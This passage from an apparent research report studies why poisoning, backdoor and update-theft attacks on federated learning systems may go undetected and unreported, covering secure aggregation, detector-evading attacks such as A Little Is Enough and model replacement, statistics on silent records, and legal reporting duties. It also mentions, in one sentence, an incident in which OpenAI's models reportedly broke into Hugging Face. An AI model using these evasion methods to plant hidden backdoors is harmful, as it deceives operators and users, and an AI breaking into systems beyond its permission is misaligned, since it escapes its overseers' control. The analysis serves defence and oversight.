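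| Review | Studies | Real deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues | 612 | About 32 | 5.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 107 | 10 | 9.3% |
| Pitsik and colleagues | 772 | 25 | 3.2% |
| *Federated learning in cancer imaging* | 68 | 6 | 8.8% |

These numbers can't be added together, because the same study may appear in several reviews. The reviews must also use different definitions or sources, since Teo and colleagues found more deployments by 2023 than Pitsik and colleagues found by 2026.

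A bigger problem is that a real deployment may have been a single training run. Garcia Santa Cruz, Shoshtarian Malak and colleagues write that federated models for medical imaging rarely reach routine clinical use. Even the number of hospitals involved can mislead, as Garcia-Dias and colleagues show by separating the sites in a project's headline figure from those that trained a model together:

| Project | Headline number of sites | Sites in live federated training |
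|---|---|---|
| RACOON (lung scans, Germany) | 38 | 6 |
| CODA (patient records and images, Quebec) | 8 | None; the training was simulated |
| FLA³ (blood counts, four countries) | 25 | 2 |
| FeTS (MRI scans of a rare cancer, six continents) | 71 | 71 |

FeTS is the clear exception, but it does not look like a system in regular use either. Its public software had its last release in October 2023, and Garcia-Dias and colleagues class it as dormant. (They built a platform of their own, FLIP, which had trained across two sites on synthetic X-rays.)

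### Banks, drug companies and governments

Interviews give some idea of the other cross-silo systems. Between May and September 2025, Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects. Their paper, *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), lists 11 as working at the production stage, six of them in health care, and the other 10 at the proof-of-concept stage.

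The 11 are people, so two of them could work on the same system, and a software provider could serve many systems. "Production" may not always mean cooperation between organisations, since one of the 11, in finance, had not yet tried to make data consistent with an outside organisation's. Kuo and colleagues conclude that adoption remains limited.

*From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes federated training of a language model across three US nuclear security laboratories, which would have obvious reasons not to disclose an attack. Companies such as Rhino and Apheris sell closed federated platforms, so their customers' systems may never appear in a paper or a public code repository.

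The software's popularity is a weak indicator of how much it is used. By September 2026, WeBank's package FATE had more than 6,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but its code hadn't changed in the previous year. Garcia-Dias and colleagues therefore class it as dormant, although WeBank could still be running it or a private successor.

### A range, and how much to trust it

| Kind of system | Low | High | Basis |
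|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and other devices | 3 | 10 | Google, Apple and Meta; the high figure allows for companies that publish little |
| Health care | 3 | 30 | The low figure assumes that the six interviewees shared some systems; the high figure treats nearly every reviewed deployment as still running |
| Drug discovery, finance, government and other uses | 4 | 60 | WeBank, Eli Lilly's TuneLab and a few others; the high figure is mostly a guess |
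| Total | 10 | 100 | |

If the number of systems grew steadily from one in December 2018 to $N$ in December 2026, their total running time would be $8 \times (1+N)/2$ system-years. That is 44 system-years for $N = 10$ and 404 for $N = 100$. A total of 100 system-years corresponds to $N = 24$.

The 60 in the last category is the least certain number. It could be too low, mainly because the searches included no Chinese queries and may have missed systems in China. The count of system-years also depends on the assumption that the number of systems grew by the same amount each year. If it had grown by the same percentage each year instead, 100 systems today would mean about 170 system-years.

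Spending provides one very rough check on the high end. IDA Ireland, the Irish government's investment agency, quotes a market-research estimate that health care spent about $36 million on federated learning in 2025. If a system cost $500,000 a year, which is only an assumption, that would pay for about 70 systems. Some of the money must have gone to pilots, so 30 health-care systems in regular use is plausible, but several hundred is not.

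### Attacks on systems that learn from the public

Centrally trained systems that learn from the public are older and more common than federated ones, so they give a rough idea of how often poisoning becomes public. NIST's three cases each came to light in a different way, none of which would work well for federated learning.

Tay posted on Twitter, so everyone could see what happened to it. Microsoft apologised within days in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" and deleted as many as 96,000 tweets. A poisoned keyboard would show its suggestions privately to each user, so the company behind it would be under much less pressure to explain them.

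Tay is also a less clear case of poisoning than its reputation suggests. People reportedly got some of the offensive tweets by asking the chatbot to repeat what they had written, which does not require the model to learn anything.

The attacks on Gmail's spam filter became known because an employee chose to describe them. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", so they needed accounts that could do this as well as the ability to send email. Bursztein does not say whether any of the four attempts succeeded.

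He also writes that Google "regularly" saw advanced spammers try this, so the four attempts are only some of those Google knew about. If they took place over about three months, the rate was around 16 a year against a single system. But spammers have an obvious reason to attack a spam filter and can do it with little effort, and neither is true for attackers of most federated systems.

Outside researchers, at the security company McAfee, noticed the poisoning of VirusTotal when they saw an unusual increase in samples of one ransomware family and looked at the files. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the files all had the same compile time and that somebody had used a tool to produce them by altering a single original. Several antivirus companies began classifying the files as ransomware even though most would not run, according to *added VirusTotal case-study*, an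 entry in a public code repository. McAfee could work out what had happened because VirusTotal shares the files it receives. In a federated system the raw data stays with the clients, so an outside researcher could not examine it.

These three cases also suggest that federated systems would produce few reports. Suppose that 1,000 centrally trained systems had each learned from the public for ten years. Three published cases in 10,000 system-years is a rate of 0.03% a year, so 100 federated system-years would produce 0.03 reports. Even if NIST's list included only a tenth of the published cases, the expected number would be 0.3, and the chance of no reports would be 74%.

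The figure of 1,000 is a guess and is probably too low, since F-Secure's examples of exposed systems include search engines, recommender systems, malware detectors and chatbots. A higher figure would make the expected number of federated reports even smaller.

### The probability of no reports

The same calculation can separate the number of attacks from the number that become public. Let $n$ be the number of system-years, $r$ the yearly attack rate per system, and $d$ the chance that somebody detects an attack and publishes it. The expected number of published attacks is $nrd$. If attacks happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of no reports is

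$$P(\text{no reports}) = e^{-nrd}$$

With 100 system-years, very different situations give the same answer:

| Attack rate per year ($r$) | Chance of detection and publication ($d$) | Attacks expected | Reports expected | Probability of no reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10% | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10% | 50% | 10 | 5 | 0.7% |

In the top row, attacks are rare and half of them become public. In the second row, attacks are ten times as common and nearly all stay hidden. The formula depends only on the product of $r$ and $d$, so finding no reports is equally likely in both cases. Someone who thought before the search that hidden attacks were twice as likely an explanation as rare attacks should still think so afterwards. Finding no reports is strong evidence only against combinations like the bottom row, where attacks are frequent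 and often become public.

More system-years would not help distinguish rare attacks from hidden ones, because the top three rows would still share the same probability of no reports. That probability falls to 14% with 400 system-years and rises to 82% with 40. Distinguishing the two explanations requires separate evidence about $r$ or $d$.

A value of 5% for $d$ is not especially pessimistic. If an operator notices a quarter of the attacks on its system and publishes reports of a fifth of those, $d$ is already 5%, and any reports that the searches missed would lower it further.

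Attackers probably target federated systems much less often than they targeted Gmail's filter. At the Gmail rate of 16 attacks a year, federated systems would have faced 1,600 attacks in 100 system-years. For the probability of no reports to be as high as 61%, no more than about 1 in 3,200 of those attacks could have become public, and such extreme secrecy seems unlikely.

### The rule of three

Surgeons face a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that has not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a formula usually called the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in $n$ operations, and $n$ is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about $3/n$.

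The rule follows from the formula for no reports. The upper limit is the rate of published attacks, $x = rd$, at which silence would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-nx} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 system-years without a report, the limit is 3% a year. But that is a limit on published attacks. To get a limit on all attacks, it has to be divided by $d$:

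| System-years | Published attacks | All attacks, if half become public | All attacks, if 1 in 20 becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 15% | 150% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 60% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 1.5% | 15% |

At a rate of 60% a year, an average system would suffer three attacks every five years. So the record is consistent with almost no attacks, but also with attacks on most federated systems within a few years of launch.

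These are upper limits, and the true rates could be far lower. The 150% comes from combining a low count of systems, a low chance of publication and a 95% limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because this kind of pessimism compounds when people combine the rule's results.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends starting from what is already known. Suppose someone expects published attacks at a rate of 0.3% a year, the higher of the two rates for centrally trained systems, but is very unsure of that rate (modeled here as an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.3%). After 100 system-years with no reports, their estimate falls only to 0.23%.

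Assuming at the start that all rates are equally likely gives an estimate of 1% and the same 3% upper limit as the rule of three. Another standard starting assumption, also meant to express no prior view, gives an estimate of 0.5%. The estimate therefore depends more on the starting assumption than on the absence of reports.

### When the assumptions fail

The attack rate has probably not been constant, and reports take time to appear. If the number of systems grew steadily to 24, half of the 100 system-years fall in about the last two and a half years. If attacks typically take two years to become public, only about 58 system-years are old enough for attacks in them to have been reported, and the limit on published attacks rises from 3% to about 5%.

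Rates also differ between systems, and an average can hide this. Intrusion detectors, for example, are more tempting targets than keyboards. If they account for only 10 of the 100 system-years, the upper limit on the rate of published attacks against them is about 30% a year, regardless of how many keyboards have had no published attacks.

Attacks may not be independent either, because many systems share software. In August 2026 a security advisory warned of a flaw in the federated client of MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging. Garcia-Dias and colleagues report that six federated learning packages, including FLARE and Flower, work with this client. They also report that an attacker who had taken over the server could run code on the participants' machines.

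One attacker exploiting such a flaw could hit many hospitals at once. Suppose the ten attacks in the second row of the probability table came as a single campaign against ten systems, with one such campaign expected per 100 system-years. If each victim decided separately whether to publish, the chance of no reports would rise from 61% to 67%. If the victims either all published or all kept quiet, the chance would be 95%.

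The same thing happens when one operator runs many models. Counting 30 Gboard models over three years as separate systems would add 90 system-years and lower the limit on published attacks from 3% to 1.6%. But that would be misleading, because one operator looks for attacks on all of them and decides what to publish.

In the extreme case, all 100 system-years belong to one company. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it detects and publishes every attack, and a 95% chance that it never publishes any. The probability of no reports is then

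$$0.95 + 0.05\,e^{-nr}$$

which stays above 95% however many models the company runs and however often people attack them. The rule of three gives no useful limit on attacks in that case. For Google, the chance of publication is probably higher than 5%, since it let Bursztein describe the attempts on Gmail, but the people responsible for Gboard may not make the same choice.

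## Why an attack could go unnoticed or unreported

Before an attack can become public, someone has to notice it and work out that a person caused it. The server's operator is usually best placed to do both. But secure aggregation, which protects clients from a prying operator, also stops the operator from seeing what a hostile client sent.

### Three clients and their masks

In the original form of secure aggregation, from 2017, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number called a mask. One client in the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. *DisAgg* (2026), which proposes a more efficient version, gives the rule as

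$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j<i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j>i} m_{ij}$$

where $x_i$ is the update from client $i$, $m_{ij}$ is the mask it shares with client $j$, and $y_i$ is what the server receives. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as a clock does at 12, so a masked value can fall anywhere in the range.

Suppose each of the three clients from the first example of a training round multiplies its update by its number of examples. A and B share the mask 4,120, A and C share 8,735, and B and C share 2,681. The numbers wrap around at 10,000.

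| Client | True value | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −4,120 − 8,735 | 7,195 |
| B | −30 | +4,120 − 2,681 | 1,409 |
| C | 120 | +8,735 + 2,681 | 1,536 |
| Total | 140 | 0 | 10,140, which wraps to 140 |

The server computes the correct total without receiving any client's true value. For a real model, each pair of clients expands a short shared seed into a separate mask for every parameter.

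If A is hostile and reports an update of −10 instead of +0.5, its value before masking becomes −1,000, and the server receives 6,145 instead of 7,195. The first number looks no more suspicious than the second, because some choice of masks would turn any update into 6,145. The total wraps to 9,090, which represents −910.

With three clients, the server can detect an unusual total but can't tell which client caused it. In a round of 6,500 phones whose updates all obey a size limit, one phone supplies at most 0.015% of the permitted total, so the sum reveals very little about any one phone's update.

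The server can't easily unmask a suspect's update later, either. If C lost its connection after agreeing on its masks, the values from A and B would add up to 8,604 instead of 20, because C's masks would still be in the sum. Clients therefore give one another pieces of their secrets, which the server can collect to remove the masks of a client that dropped out. But if C was only slow, the server could then read its update when it arrived. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes the solution, a second mask that each client keeps private. The server recovers the private masks of clients that finished and the shared masks of clients that dropped out. To inspect A's update, it would need both kinds of mask for A, and the protocol is designed to keep it from getting both.

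*SAFELearning* (2021) points out that this secrecy lets an attacker submit any parameters, and that the server may have no test data to check the result. It proposes adding up the updates in random subgroups and inspecting each subgroup's total. A hostile phone would supply 2% of the total in a subgroup of 50, which is much easier to notice than 0.015% in a group of 6,500. However, each honest user would then be hidden among 50 people instead of 6,500.

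### Honest updates that look hostile

A server that can read every update still has to distinguish hostile updates from harmless but unusual ones. A phone whose owner types in two languages will send unusual updates, and so will a phone with a faulty app or a hospital that treats a rare disease. The clients that F-Secure's detector repeatedly flagged turned out to be unusual for similarly innocent reasons.

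Attackers can also hide inside this natural variation. The FLPoison benchmark by Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu and colleagues includes an attack called A Little Is Enough, which shifts each parameter by a carefully chosen number of standard deviations, $z$, from the honest average. The attacker picks the largest $z$ that satisfies

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f}$$

where $n$ is the number of clients, $f$ is the number of hostile ones, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$.

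With 50 clients, 10 of them hostile, the right-hand side is 24/40, or 0.6, and $z$ is about 0.25. The hostile value is then closer to the average than roughly 80% of the honest values, so a server that discarded the most unusual values would discard honest ones first. The attack needs many hostile clients, though, because the formula allows no shift with only one or two among 50.

Another attack in the benchmark copies an honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much influence. Heyi Zhang and colleagues call the copies indistinguishable from legitimate updates, which is true of each copy on its own. But a server that could compare updates would detect exact duplicates, so a careful attacker would vary them slightly.

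An attacker who knows how the detector works can train against it. In the version of model replacement that the benchmark describes, the hostile client minimises

$$\alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{ano}}$$

The first term rewards the client for learning the backdoor along with its ordinary task, and the second penalises it for looking abnormal. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the attack harder to detect but usually weaker.

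Detection is even harder if phones add privacy noise themselves. Suppose a model has 1 million parameters, and each phone limits its update to a size of 0.5 and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every parameter. The noise has a size of about 1, so the server would receive a noisy update of size about 1.12 from both honest and hostile phones.

If the server adds the noise, it can run its checks first. But the differential privacy guarantee limits how well anyone who later investigates the finished model can tell whether a particular client took part, whether that client was honest or an attacker.

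### False alarms at scale

The F-Secure project's detector of poisoned tables gives an idea of how much work false alarms can create. Its strict and lenient settings both caught nearly every poisoned table, with false-alarm rates of about 6% and 0.1% respectively. The table below applies those rates to the project's live test, which had 40,000 tables a day, and to a round of 6,500 phones in which 0.01% are hostile.

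| Setting | False alarms per day, live test | False alarms per round of phones | Hostile phones caught per round | Share of phone alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2,400 | 390 | 0.65 | 1 in 600 |
| Lenient | 40 | 6.5 | 0.65 | 1 in 11 |

The phone figures are optimistic because the detector was designed for tables of program launches and for attacks its designers already knew. A detector for keyboard updates would probably make more mistakes.

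The live test rejected about 40 tables a day, the number the lenient setting would reject with no attackers. But one poisoned table a day would have raised the count only from 40 to 41. The researchers would have found it only by investigating that client.

Google could not realistically inspect every phone that sends a suspicious update, so the practical response is to discard the update. This protects the model, but nobody learns whether there was an attack.

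### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, backdoor attackers usually aim to evade detection without disrupting normal service, which is what an ordinary accuracy test measures. Suppose an operator tests a 75%-accurate model on 10,000 examples, one of which contains the attacker's trigger. The backdoor can change the score by at most 0.01 percentage points, while choosing a different 10,000 examples would typically change it by about 0.4 points.

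Untargeted poisoning is easier to notice because it works by reducing accuracy, but the drop can be hard to attribute to an attack. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments, norm bounding usually kept the drop below one point. A drop that small could also come from a new version of the app, a change in what people type or a badly chosen learning rate.

Even an attack that makes the model collapse may go unrecognized. Engineers have good reason to restore the last working copy, tighten the limit on the size of updates and restart training. If nobody investigates further, the company will have recorded the attack as a failed training run.

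### Copying updates without touching the model

Unlike poisoning, gradient inversion doesn't have to change the model or the updates, because a server operator or an intruder can copy the updates and analyse them on another computer. Training continues normally, the model's accuracy stays the same, and checks on the updates find nothing wrong.

The copies can also be small. Suliman and Leith's method for listing typed words needs only the changes in the word biases. For a dictionary of 9,502 words, at four bytes per number, those changes take up about 38 kilobytes per phone. Copies from a round of 6,500 phones would total about 250 megabytes, which might not set off an alarm for unusually large transfers.

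The best remaining evidence is in the server's access logs. They could show that:

- an account opened the storage or memory where updates were waiting
- somebody changed the server's software so that it saved updates instead of discarding them
- the server sent a different model to a few clients, as in the attacks that alter the model
- almost all the clients in a round had registered shortly before, which could mean that they were fake

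A log shows that somebody accessed files, but not what they did with them, so a theft may look the same as an engineer opening those files to fix a fault. Google says that it gives nobody access to individual Gboard updates, which would make a log entry showing such access suspicious. But on Templar, everyone could read the stored updates, so copying them was normal. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete log entries, and many logs expire before anyone thinks to check them.

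Logs are least useful if the operator is the attacker, because the operator keeps them. They also do little to detect a consortium member that studies the shared model on its own computers, as in MELLODDY's privacy tests.

Victims are unlikely to work out what happened. If a private message became public, its author would suspect the recipient, malware or a stolen backup long before thinking of a keyboard's training system.

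### Which laws require a report

An operator that discovers an attack may have no legal duty to report it, particularly if no personal data leaked. The table lists the main European and American rules.

| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline | Poisoned model with no leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours, where feasible | Usually not covered |
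| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days at most, or less for the worst cases | Only if it leads to serious harm or violates fundamental rights |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited flaw, or a severe incident affecting a digital product's security | 24 hours | Possibly covered |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | Covered only if the financial effect is large |
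| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | Unauthorised access to or use of unprotected health information | 60 days | Not covered |
| US medical device rules | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | Usually 30 days | Covered if it makes a device malfunction dangerously |

Most deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the problem. An attack that nobody notices therefore never triggers a report.

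#### Data protection

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. An attacker who poisons a model by sending an invented update from a phone probably doesn't cause such a breach, because everyone else's data stays where it was and nobody else sees it.

The answer changes if the attacker poisons a hospital's model by altering real patient records, because alteration counts as a data breach even if the records never leave the building. Someone could also argue that the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board said in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If a model has memorised data about identifiable people, tampering with the model might alter that data, but this would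 be a bold reading of the law in a typical poisoning case.

An intruder who copies model updates is more likely to cause a reportable breach, because attackers can often extract raw training data from them, as NIST warns. The organisation could still decide that reconstruction was unlikely and the risk too low to report. That judgement would be easier to defend for an image model trained on large batches than for a keyboard model.

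According to LexBlog (2025), the European Commission has proposed raising the threshold for reporting breaches, so that regulators would have to be notified only if a breach is likely to cause a high risk. The proposal would also extend the deadline to 96 hours. It was not yet law in the latest information found by a search up to 6 December 2026. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* describes it as awaiting a decision by a committee of the European Parliament, with the latest amendments dated 27 July 2026.

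Even under the current rule, the notice goes to a regulator, which does not normally publish it. The organisation must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high.

#### The AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's wording that the AI system may lead to the harm "directly or indirectly". A backdoor in a medical model could therefore qualify if it contributed to a wrong treatment, but not if engineers found it before anyone used it.

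*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, generally gives providers 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Within those limits, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Establishing the cause may be the hardest part when a model has been poisoned.

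The timetable is awkward. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems but did not postpone Article 73:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to report serious incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules for listed uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

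In December 2026, therefore, the reporting duty is in force but the provisions that define which systems are high-risk are not, so a provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same two later dates and lists the Act as due to take full effect in August 2028.

Many federated systems will remain outside the EU AI Act's reporting duty even after it takes effect. Phone keyboards are not on the list of high-risk uses. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Federated training updates a model's parameters every round, but routine training probably does not count as a design change. For AI medical devices, the Act requires reports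 only of fundamental rights violations, while other harms fall under the EU's medical device rules.

One part of Article 73 could help investigators because it requires a provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A provider that overwrote a poisoned model while testing repairs might break this rule.

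In September 2025, the European Commission announced draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A search up to 6 December 2026 found no final version. Bastians and Herbosch (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026) argue that the EU AI Act covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but may not cover future incidents.

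#### Product security and American rules

The Cyber Resilience Act is the European law most likely to cover a poisoned model from which no data leaked. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* says that manufacturers have had to report severe incidents affecting the security of their digital products since 11 September 2026. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, includes incidents that damage a product's integrity as well as those that damage confidentiality. A backdoor that made a commercial intrusion detector ignore an attacker would seem to qualify, but one that made a keyboard suggest an insult might not be severe enough.

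The law would also apply if somebody exploited a flaw like those in NVIDIA FLARE in a product sold in the EU. It does not cover a credit model that a bank builds only for its own use, because the bank isn't selling a product. Reports go to national response teams and ENISA through a confidential platform, so a report could exist without appearing in any public register.

Reports made under two of the American rules are more likely to become public. Listed companies disclose important incidents in public filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Food and Drug Administration publishes reports about faulty medical devices in its MAUDE database. A poisoned medical model could appear in MAUDE as a malfunction, with no mention of federated learning. The searches up to 6 December 2026 did not cover the filings or MAUDE.

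The securities rule would rarely apply to an attack on a phone keyboard, because damage to a single language model would have to be extraordinary to matter to investors in a company as large as Google. HIPAA and most state breach laws protect personal information, so they would cover the theft of model updates in some cases, but not poisoning by itself.

### Operators and researchers who might speak up

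A large company can compare a new model with the current one before releasing it, and a serious loss of quality in a product with a billion users would cost far more than the comparison. Such a check should catch most untargeted poisoning that does real damage, but Shejwalkar and colleagues write that untargeted poisoning can stay undetected for a long time.

Operators also sometimes disclose attacks voluntarily, as Google did with those on Gmail's filter. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the public and to European regulators, according to Bastians and Herbosch. That attack would have been hard to keep secret because it had an outside victim, unlike a poisoned update that a server rejects.

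Independent researchers also have a strong incentive to find and report an attack, because the first documented one on a production federated system would attract a lot of attention. They can investigate phone models most easily, since anyone can extract the finished model from the app, as Suliman and Leith did, and test it.

It is hard to know which phrases to test. With a dictionary of 9,502 words, there are about 860 billion possible three-word triggers, and a computer that checked a million a second would need 10 days to try them all. For four-word triggers, such as "pasta from Astoria tastes" in Dao and colleagues' experiment, it would need about 260 years. Researchers have faster methods, but these can miss triggers. If they found a phrase with an offensive completion, they would still have to show that an attacker had planted it, because people also type offensive things.

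Outsiders can do much less with a model that belongs to a few banks or drug companies, because they cannot download it. Researchers the consortium hires may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, as the prize-challenge attackers did.

### Records that could prove an attack

Better records would not make every attack visible, but they could let an operator prove one that it already suspected.

| Record | What it could prove | Main weakness | Privacy cost |
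|---|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | Which client's key approved an update | A thief may have stolen the key | Links a person's device to its updates |
| Every version of the global model | When a backdoor appeared | Does not identify the sender | Allows comparisons before and after someone joins or leaves |
| Proof that each update obeyed the rules | That no accepted update exceeded the size limit | A backdoor can obey the limit | Low if the proof reveals nothing else, but it takes extra computation |
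| Proof that the server combined the updates correctly | That the operator did not add, drop or change updates | Says nothing about whether clients were honest | Low, with the same extra computation |
| Access logs that nobody can alter unnoticed | Who opened or copied the updates | Does not show what they did next | Records when people's devices took part |

Old model versions are probably the most useful records to keep for the storage they need. A model with 10 million parameters takes about 40 megabytes, so keeping all 2,000 versions from a long training run would take about 80 gigabytes. An investigator who knew the trigger could test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. Eleven tests would be enough to find the round when the backdoor appeared, provided it did not fade and return.

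That would narrow the search to the clients in one round. If those clients had signed their updates, the operator could then check what each one sent. Signatures also prevent the operator from inventing a hostile update and blaming a client, since only the client's key can produce its signature.

Under secure aggregation, a signature on a masked update proves only that the client sent some random-looking numbers. Each client could also send a cryptographic fingerprint of its unmasked update. In a later dispute, the client could reveal that update, and anyone could check it against the fingerprint. The client would have to prove at the time of sending that the fingerprint and the masked update matched, because otherwise an attacker could fingerprint a harmless update and send a poisoned one. Honest clients would also have to keep their old updates in case of a dispute, which creates another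 copy of sensitive data that could be stolen.

A client can prove that its hidden update is within the size limit without revealing anything else about it. In the three-client example, if the limit were 0.5, A could not produce such a proof for an update of −10, so the server would reject the update before adding up the total. A's signed, rejected update would be useful evidence, but a bug could also have produced it. To show intent, an investigator would still need evidence such as a hundred newly registered devices sending nearly identical updates.

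Keeping signed updates and old model versions is much easier to justify in a consortium than on phones. Banks and hospitals in a consortium already know who the other members are, and their contracts could require signatures, set a date for deleting the records and give an outside auditor the logs. But they would have to restrict access to the old model versions, because the difference between two versions reveals more about each member when there are only ten members. Phone users would give up more privacy, because a signed history of updates would create a lasting link between their devices and information about what they typed.
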